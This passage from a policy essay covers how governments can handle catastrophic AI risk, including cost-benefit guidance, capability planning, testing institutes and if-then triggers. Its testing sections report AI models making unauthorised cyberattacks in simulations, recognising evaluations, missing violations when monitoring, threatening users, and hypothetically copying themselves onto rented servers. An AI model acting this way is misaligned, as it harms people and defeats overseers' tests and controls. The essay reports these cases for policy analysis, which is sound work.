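The main American instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' rules. The 2003 version tells agencies that cannot estimate probabilities to present several plausible scenarios, add any information about which is most likely, and consider doing more research first. Farber objects that it does not explain how to write the scenarios or what to do with them. An agency could describe a loss-of-control scenario in an appendix and then base its decision entirely on the costs it could count.

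Farber wants OMB to tell agencies about tools such as α-maxmin and robust decision making, and to make them explain which they used. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposed three changes for risks that could kill at least tens of millions of people:

- An amendment to Circular A-4 would require agencies to estimate the costs and benefits as well as they can, and also to explain in words why the policy makes sense.
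- Non-binding principles would ask agencies to keep a register of relevant catastrophic risks, and not to dismiss one only because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off.
- An executive order would make agencies send the White House a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks and proposals for reducing them.

The yearly plan would probably shift agencies' effort the most, because an agency has to notice a risk before it can analyse a rule about it. Congress could also ask agencies about the plan.

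OMB revised the circular in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025, according to OMB's *Regulatory Matters*. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, so American agencies again follow the guidance that Farber criticised. OMB had also revised Circular A-94, a related circular on federal spending, in 2023, and *Guidance Is Not Enough* noted in 2025 that OMB had left that revision in place.

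Better guidance in Circular A-4 would have had little effect on American AI policy in 2026, because the circular covers formal rulemaking and the administration has acted mainly through a voluntary framework and export controls. The circular also does not cover how a testing institute should choose which model to examine next.

### Weitzman's theorem

Cost-benefit analysis can be hard to apply to catastrophes even when someone supplies the probabilities. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, the expected cost of a catastrophic risk can be infinite if the risk is fat-tailed, meaning that extreme events are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

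The theorem combines two assumptions. First, an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. Economists often assume that it becomes 100 times as valuable if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as valuable if consumption falls to a hundredth. Second, the chance of each deeper fall shrinks too slowly to offset the dollar's rising value.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its current level, each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely, and each tenfold fall makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. The first fall adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The second adds 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, the third adds 100, and the total grows without limit. Maximizing expected value would then require society to give up almost everything it has now to protect the future. If each further fall were only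 a thousandth as likely as the one before, the falls would add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would level off just above 1.1.

Weitzman's example was climate change. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate of a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the risk follows a bell curve, warming above about six degrees is very unlikely, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent. Evidence on moderate warming cannot establish which distribution is right.

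Nobody should take the infinite answer literally. Phillips-Robins points out that extinction limits how bad things can get, and that people accept some risk of death in return for other things they value. But with a limit, the answer depends on where the analyst sets it. In the first example, stopping at a thousandth of today's consumption gives a total of 111, while stopping at a ten-thousandth gives 1,111. Almost all of each total comes from the last case, which is also the least understood.

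Phillips-Robins therefore treats such figures as rough guides and asks for a convincing argument in words alongside them. Requiring an argument also guards against what philosophers call fanaticism, letting a tiny chance of an enormous outcome override everything else. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. If extinction counts as bad enough, that suggestion could justify a ban. An agency that had to explain how an accelerator could destroy the Earth would find the case for a ban much weaker than it looked from multiplying the probability by the harm.

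### When every choice could end badly

Phillips-Robins rejects worst-case rules, partly because they can block useful things. Suppose trials show that a new heart drug is safe and would save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Regulators following maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein's proposal avoids this result because it limits such rules to cases without usable probabilities, and here the experts have given one.

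It is harder to answer when both restricting AI and allowing it could lead to catastrophe. AI could help someone start a pandemic, and it could help doctors stop one. Kolt adds that heavy restrictions might hold back tools that make AI safer. An official can add such dangers to the table. For example, a fourth future might contain a natural pandemic that AI-designed drugs could have shortened, with losses of $350 billion under strict limits, $220 billion under hardening and $200 billion under waiting. Strict limits now have the largest possible loss of the three options, so maximin picks hardening. The rule seemed to favour restriction earlier only because the table left out the worst harm that restriction could do.

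Maximin can also fail to give an answer. Phillips-Robins notes that no policy rules out a terrible pandemic, so a regulator cannot choose by asking which policy prevents the worst case. The rule still works if some policies make the worst case less bad, as in the table. But if loss of control would kill everyone under all three policies, they tie. Minimax regret would still pick hardening, because no policy has any regret in a future where they all do equally badly, so only the other two futures affect the choice.

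Both rules undervalue a policy that makes a disaster less likely but no less severe. Much AI safety work is of this kind. A regulator could describe the futures differently, for example by whether a safety technique works, but would then need to estimate the probability of disaster in each one.

The most serious objection, which also applies to the urgency grid, is that deciding which futures to list requires an unstated estimate of how likely they are. Phillips-Robins argues that an official who has such an estimate might as well do the full calculation. The economist Milton Friedman argued more broadly that people who refuse to state odds still act as if they had them. For example, someone who calls the risk of a subway attack unknowable but takes the train anyway is treating that risk as small.

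In a well-known experiment, people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls over one with an unknown mixture, whether they have to bet on red or blue. No single set of odds for the unknown urn explains both choices. Farber thinks this caution can make sense outside the laboratory, because if two models of a situation disagree completely, both may be wrong in ways nobody has considered, just as the urn might also contain green balls.

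Friedman is still right that a choice implies a bet about probabilities, and an official can work out what it is. In the original table, hardening has a lower expected loss than waiting once the combined chance of misuse and loss of control passes about 16 to 18 percent. Strict limits have the lowest expected loss only if loss of control is more likely than not. Someone who puts the chance of loss of control at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in ten can therefore agree that strict limits are the wrong choice, and should focus on how likely a wave of misuse is.

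That agreement depends on the size of the losses. If loss of control were a thousand times more damaging, strict limits would have the lowest expected loss once the chance of losing control passed about 1 in 900. The two people's estimates would then fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and the regulator would again have to decide which of them to believe.

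## Preparing response capabilities instead of ranking risks

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare for AI crises using capability-based planning, a method from defence and emergency planning. For example, an AI company's unreleased model might copy itself onto rented servers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally make the cloud provider shut the servers down, even if they don't know how likely this crisis is. Asking the same questions about many different crises produces a list of response capabilities, the things a government must be able to do in an emergency.

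Planners write a varied set of scenarios, work out what the government would have to do in each, and fund capabilities that are useful in many scenarios or have no substitute. For example, a secure line between officials and AI developers might help in nine scenarios out of ten. A legal power to cut off computing power might help in only two, but those two may be impossible to stop without it. Both deserve funding before a tool that helps in only one scenario and has a good substitute.

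### The American list of capabilities

The United States tried this on a national scale after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 disaster scenarios, and the Department of Homeland Security listed the tasks that each would require. By 2005 the department had listed more than 1,600 tasks, marked about 300 of them as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities. Its *Target Capabilities List* (2007), which the department's disaster agency, FEMA, used in its planning, has 37.

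The list includes targets that people can check in an exercise, such as evacuating the affected population within 72 hours when a disaster comes with advance warning. A comparable measure for AI might be how long it takes every large cloud provider to shut down a model after a government order.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought responders already knew how to handle them. The department said that terrorism dominated the scenarios because the country had less experience with it. Some state and local officials objected that the scenarios did not reflect the risks they faced.

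Mengesha and colleagues argue that this choice skewed the list towards terrorism. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the skew was real but limited. Thirty of the 36 capabilities were useful for natural and accidental disasters as well as attacks, since rescuers do much the same work after a bombing as after an earthquake, but the prevention capabilities all concerned terrorism. Most of the grant money also went towards countering terrorism, but laws and presidential directives had called for that emphasis, so better scenarios probably would not have changed it.

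A poorly balanced set of scenarios can therefore still produce a useful list of capabilities if different crises need the same responses, but it can also leave gaps. One of the 15 scenarios was a major cyberattack, yet none of the 37 capabilities is specifically for responding to one.

The department had more trouble using the list to direct money. It told the working groups that set the targets not to let existing resources limit their thinking, and the list committed no federal funding. GAO's *Emergency Management* found that the department had not finished an inventory of federal response capabilities, so it could not fully compare what it had with what it needed. HSToday reports a later finding that FEMA still had not determined what the federal government would need to close the gaps, many of which were long-standing.

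The government eventually replaced the list with a set of "core capabilities". The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* assigned each of the 37 old capabilities to a single new one, so much of the old list survived under new names. Mengesha and colleagues complain that scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping American planning long after the threats had changed. AI changes much faster than hurricanes, so a list for AI crises would go out of date sooner.

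### The British assessment

Britain's closest equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment. The Cabinet Office reports that the 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities and that, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results. The findings are internal, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities are weak.

The assessment tests the government against reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it also depends on the risk-ranking system that capability-based planning is meant to replace. The public register has no such scenario for AI. Unless the classified version has one, officials could judge all 23 capabilities adequate without asking who would shut down an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues still consider the assessment the only existing way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They add that no single body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities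 the government needs across departments.

The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to consider several scenarios for each one, and will apply the lessons starting in 2027. This may help, since planners before 2020 might have prepared for more than influenza if they had considered more than one pandemic scenario.

### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of the method for four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power through AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

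To avoid the imbalance of the American scenarios, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions for each kind of crisis and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For loss of control, they asked whether a few actors or many had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Three questions give eight combinations for each kind of crisis, and the four kinds together produced just under 30 scenarios. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, they kept the more severe.

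They described each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment", which means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. They then rated capabilities against scenarios on five criteria:

- Applicability: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Deployability: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared it?
- Necessity: would the response fail without it because nothing could take its place?
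- Effectiveness, on a three-point scale from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis.
- Side effects, on a three-point scale from money and staff time alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk.

Rating effectiveness and side effects separately shows when a power is both very effective and very harmful. For example, a power to switch off every data centre in a region might stop a rogue system, but it could also stop the hospitals that rely on those data centres from working. A combined score would hide this conflict by giving the power a middling rating.

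### Five rules for choosing capabilities

A government needs a decision rule to turn the ratings into priorities, and the pilot included five. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes the test.

| Rule | Test in each scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable and at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
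| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

"No-regret" is looser than the regret used in minimax regret, since it does not compare a capability with the best available choice.

Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible bodies to work on the crisis) and joint international action at the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on these before it agrees on how likely each crisis is or how cautious to be. Under the decisive-only rule, however, containing deployed systems scored highest, passing in 32 percent of scenarios (about nine), while institutional mobilisation passed in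 only 4 percent (about one).

The agreement between the other four rules is weaker evidence than it looks. All four require a capability to be at least partly effective, so coordination, which helps a little in almost every crisis, will do well under each of them. The only rule that required more than partial effectiveness produced a different order.

Coordination is still a sensible place to start because some of it takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking which contacts officials already have with AI developers, their suppliers and foreign regulators. Officials built such contacts during the 2007–08 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had little time to do it.

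### When one missing capability ruins the response

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. The biological scenarios needed far fewer.

This makes a ranked list a poor guide to spending on loss of control. Suppose, for illustration, that a response needs 12 capabilities and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all 12 work is about 28 percent. Making one of them perfect raises that chance to 31 percent, and leaving one out reduces it to zero. A government that funded only the top three capabilities on the list would get almost no protection against such a crisis, and would do better to build a modest version of all 12.

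Governments are also less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to biological attacks or cyberattacks. The pilot measured the gap between the capabilities that scenarios called for and those a competent government could use without preparation. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration, but 38 percent for biological attacks and 36 percent for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible, since most rich countries already have public health laboratories and cyber response teams. It supports preparing more for loss of control than its place on a risk register would suggest, though a large gap may also be expensive to close.

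### How much weight the pilot can bear

The researchers themselves rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed, each at most twice, and they present the results mainly as an illustration of the method. Rating all 65 against the 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs, which would take one expert about 300 hours at ten minutes a pair. A reliable study would need several experts for each pair. A government could pay for this, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers.

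Whoever writes the scenarios would still influence the ranking even with more raters. Because the pilot gives every scenario the same weight, adding ten more cyberattack scenarios would push cyber capabilities up the list. The scenarios also imply a forecast of AI progress. Mengesha and colleagues compared them with five pictures of AI in 2030 from the UK's Government Office for Science. Every scenario was compatible with at least two of the five, but only about 14 percent were compatible with "Slow Burn", in which progress is slow. A minister who expects slow progress could reasonably object that most of the list is preparation for a future that will not happen.

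The ratings also leave out the cost of building each capability. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method ranks capabilities by priority but does not set a budget, and that it leaves the timing of when to start building them to triggers. An agency would still have to estimate how much protection each million pounds buys, as it would under the expected-harm rule.

### Why preparation is underfunded

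In the paper on the coordination gap in developers' safety policies, Mengesha gives a partly financial reason why those policies neglect what happens if prevention fails. A developer that builds an emergency cut-off for its models pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to hospitals, banks and other companies, so each firm would prefer somebody else to pay.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which no government has adopted. A public authority would publish crisis scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. For instance, a developer might plan to move its customers to a second cloud provider during an emergency in which that provider plans to shut down.

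Companies could earn lighter regulation, public computing time or government contracts by filing good emergency plans, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act on them. The bond is important because a plan is easy to write. Lighter regulation is a risky reward, since a company with an excellent plan may still have a dangerous model, and relaxing its other duties could make an emergency more likely.

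### The argument for resilience

Other researchers want to shift effort towards resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think making models safer and restricting access to them will not be enough.

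Kapoor and Narayanan give the fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restrictions on access depend on a single chokepoint, and that a cheaper way to train models could defeat them. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions give governments a few months at most, which they should use to strengthen defences. One defence they recommend is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

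Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders a great deal because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. People made the internet safer with better software, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years, when teenagers could take down major websites, were painful. Hospitals, schools and power grids could face a similar period now. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the resulting risks.

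Kapoor and Narayanan also explain convincingly why governments neglect resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict a company with one order, but could not secure every hospital network in the country that way.

### Harm that nobody can repair

The computer security precedent is persuasive for misuse that people can recover from. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but no response can undo a disaster that kills most of the population or leaves an AI system permanently in control. Mengesha wants much more preparation but accepts that prevention still comes first in expected-value calculations for existential risk, and argues only that the next unit of effort may achieve more outside prevention. The Federation of American Scientists makes resilience one of five pillars of policy, which also include testing models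 and limiting access to dangerous capabilities. It warns against using resilience to excuse neglect of prevention.

How much to spend on recovery depends on how well prevention works and how much of the damage people could repair. Suppose a cyberattack has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cause $10 billion in damage. Preparations that halve the damage are worth $50 million a year. If better prevention cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, the same preparations are worth $5 million. If nobody could repair any of the damage, the preparations are worth nothing, however likely the attack is. Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience largely because they expect restrictions to fail, while someone who expects that nobody would survive losing control of AI will put nearly everything into prevention.

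Some response capabilities could still help against irreversible harm if officials used them early enough. In the pilot, the existential scenarios required four containment capabilities that the less severe global catastrophes did not: cutting off computing, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A government could use these to stop an escaped model before it did lasting damage. But it would have to create the legal powers beforehand, and agree on procedures with cloud companies and rehearse them, because a model that can copy itself may spread to other countries while officials are still deciding who is in charge.

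## Paying for evidence and setting triggers for action

A government that has prepared emergency powers over AI still has to decide what would make it use them. It can pay for tests and trials that show how dangerous a model is, and it can agree beforehand what it will do if the results are bad. Testing takes staff and money that could otherwise go to defences, so the government needs a way to judge when evidence is worth gathering.

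### What evidence is worth

The value of information is how much it improves a decision. Consider a safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if a danger is real. If there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, going without the safeguard costs 5 on average, which is less than 10. A regulator that knew whether the danger was real would pay the 10 only when it was, or 0.5 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 4.5, which is the most any test could be worth.

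| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice without evidence | Average cost without evidence | Average cost with perfect knowledge | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguard | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | No safeguard | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30% | Safeguard | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | Safeguard | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Evidence is most valuable when a danger has a 10 percent chance, because the two choices then cost the same and a test result is most likely to decide between them. A danger with a 90 percent chance would rank first by risk but near the bottom of a list of things to study, because the regulator should buy the safeguard anyway.

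Experts dispute the probability, but the regulator needs only a rough estimate. If every serious estimate is above 10 percent, the regulator can skip the study and buy the safeguard. A study could be worth a lot if the estimates fall on both sides of 10 percent.

Evidence is worth nothing if it arrives after the harm. If there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and a real danger has an even chance of striking before the test is finished, waiting for the result has an expected cost of 5.5, and the test is worth 4.5 instead of 9. At a 30 percent chance of danger, the expected cost of waiting is 16.5, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the regulator should buy the safeguard at once.

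### How testing institutes choose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies AI risks with serious security implications. In March 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that these include cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. AISI has listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is to receive an additional £120 million, which HM Treasury announced in October, for testing, research and technical standards.

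Its American counterpart, CAISI, has $10 million a year. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. Spending on demonstrable risks is easier to defend in a budget hearing, but some evidence about them already exists. An institute that studied only those risks would learn little about loss of control, the risk on which estimates differ most.

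Neither institute appears to calculate the value of a test before running it. AISI's recent work suggests that it takes a rougher approach and lets incidents determine much of what it looks for. After models from several companies attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests, AISI checked whether OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests, which AISI ran before the model's release. Another AI system simulated the surroundings so that nothing real could be harmed. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The test was sensible because the incidents had made the danger plausible without showing whether the new model would behave the same way.

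AISI also has to keep building harder tests. The first success on a test is informative, but once every leading model passes, running it again won't change anyone's decision. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Both models solved what had been AISI's hardest test of this kind.

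Officials can use some measurements to estimate how long they have to act. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Work on a defence that takes two years to build therefore has to start before testers find the dangerous skill in a closed model, if the defence is to be ready when open-weight models catch up.

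Testing can be quick enough to change a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filtering system turned off, the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that eleven days before the public release, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had already refused these requests, so the change strengthened a second layer of protection. Still, few other kinds of evidence about AI have changed a decision within two weeks.

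### A trial with 153 novices

Most biology tests of AI models consist of questions, so they can't show whether a model's answers would help a beginner in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

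The participants used a harmless virus and worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

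This result is weaker than it looks, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An official who had put the chance that AI doubled those odds at 50 percent should lower it to about 40 percent, a small change for eight weeks of laboratory time.

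The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models are therefore unlikely to give beginners a huge boost, but could quite possibly give them a modest one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

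Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The forum is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them. These precautions matter because the companies would benefit from a finding of no effect.

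It is unclear how far the results apply to the models of late 2026, because the participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. Some obstacles came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could remove those obstacles, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems already make fewer such errors. Other obstacles, such as contamination of cells, take practice to overcome and may last longer. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biology between GPT-6.2 Astra and earlier models, but it used benchmarks, and the trial's main lesson is that benchmarks can be misleading about what happens in a laboratory.

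Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the equipment and materials, and they tested beginners, while a trained biologist might get far more from the same model. A government could reasonably use the trial to question claims that AI had already made virus-building easy for anyone by mid-2025. It would need a new trial, with current models and more participants, to decide whether to hold back a model today. Screening DNA orders makes sense whatever a new trial finds, so the government would not need one to decide on that.

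### If-then commitments and early-warning indicators

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a model turns out to have a particular capability. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the developer will keep it private until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. The capability is the trigger, an observable condition agreed in advance. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

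At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for these levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

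Early-warning indicators follow trends across many models and companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends that governments track a few of them and tie each to a decision point, so that a change in the indicator leads to a policy response. These indicators include how fast AI spreads, how long it can work on its own and how much AI research it does.

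| Arrangement | Status | Who sets the trigger | Who measures | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability levels | In use | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some outside testers | OpenAI |
| EU compute threshold | In use | EU legislators | The developer | The developer, which must notify the Commission |
| Federation's indicators | Proposed | Government, with outside advice | Government | Policymakers, at decision points still to be chosen |

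An indicator is of limited use without a decision point, as Britain found in November 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned about companies using AI to build their next models. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the letter, Anthropic had reported that AI was leading 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

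The prime minister responded the next day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement, promised that AISI would publish proposed standards, and asked companies to be transparent. This was fast for a government, but ministers had to devise the response after the warning arrived. If Parliament had decided in February that AISI could inspect a developer's internal models once AI led 10 percent of that developer's research, the power would already have been available by November.

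### How triggers fail

People disagree about what threshold should trigger action. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell ordinary AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. AISI's *Technical primer* reserves that term for full automation, and notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A trigger set at full automation would be easy to justify but might fire too late to be useful. A trigger set at 26 percent would depend on what Anthropic means by "leading" research.

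The earlier calculation offers a way around part of this dispute. A safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth buying once the chance of danger reaches 10 percent. That threshold would be 1 percent if the safeguard cost 1, and 50 percent if it cost 50. Less expensive actions should therefore be triggered at lower probabilities of danger. Officials may find it easy to agree on what would justify sending two inspectors, even if they cannot agree on what would justify halting a training run.

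Models that behave differently when tested are a more serious problem. ai-monitor, citing AISI's letter, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was under evaluation in 85 percent of test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, but it makes a good result much less reassuring. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that detects that its surroundings are simulated may attack because it predicts no real harm.

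A small loss of reliability can make a test worthless. If a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 9 percent. That is just low enough to go without the safeguard that costs 10. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, a pass leaves the chance at 19 percent. The regulator should then buy the safeguard whatever the result, so it has wasted its money on the test.

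Using one model to check another does not reliably solve this. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of known violations when it monitored another model, and its miss rate rose to 51 percent when it could also read that model's written reasoning.

The remaining weakness is that a trigger can fire without anyone having to act. Under most if-then commitments, the company that sets the threshold and runs the test also stands to lose from a bad result. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is commercially understandable, but it means the least careful developer can loosen the rules for others. Outside evaluators help only if they can report freely. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted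 much of the evidence one evaluator published.

California has gone furthest in making these promises legally binding. Large developers that break the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53 face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's cutoff for large developers, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Developers still choose the thresholds in their frameworks and can change them if they publish the change and their reasons.

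### Incident reports as evidence

An incident shows what a model did in real use, so some of the doubts about tests don't apply to it. Someone has already borne the harm, and a reporting rule lets everyone else learn from it. Without such a rule, companies decide what the public finds out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

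Regulators can also collect reports from victims, who have less reason to protect a developer. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which has not yet passed, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham told Byrne's committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But victims often have to guess whether an attacker used AI, and they may guess "yes" more often when AI is in the news.

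A regulator can learn little about a system's risk from the number of incidents unless it also knows how much people used the system. Ten failures would be alarming in a thousand runs but might not be in a billion. The regulator could ask developers that report incidents to include the number of runs, at almost no extra cost. Even good reporting can warn of a catastrophe only if smaller failures of the same kind come first.

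### Acting before the evidence arrives

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance could leave them unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm. The 2025 edition mentions early-warning systems as one way to ease the dilemma.

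Supporters of evidence-based policy worry more about acting early. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They had a point, because a law against a danger that doesn't exist still imposes costs and uses up staff and political attention that a better-documented danger may need. California Governor Gavin Newsom used similar reasoning that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the state's SB 53.

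Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a record without disasters can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth mission, after nine successes had helped persuade engineers to discount warnings. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to examine the article closely, but they don't make it wrong.

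More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban on a type of model, but it is also a reason to adopt registration, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. Of the seven jurisdictions they checked in February 2025, only the EU had enacted incident reporting.

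The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had also called for a registry and incident reporting, without saying what regulators should do about either, and in a 2025 article in *Science* a larger group argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much proof a burdensome restriction needs. Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the burden of extra paperwork negligible, since an agency as small as the AI Office has to read it. More importantly, documentation does not stop a disaster, so a government that adopts only evidence-gathering rules is choosing to wait even if the danger is close.

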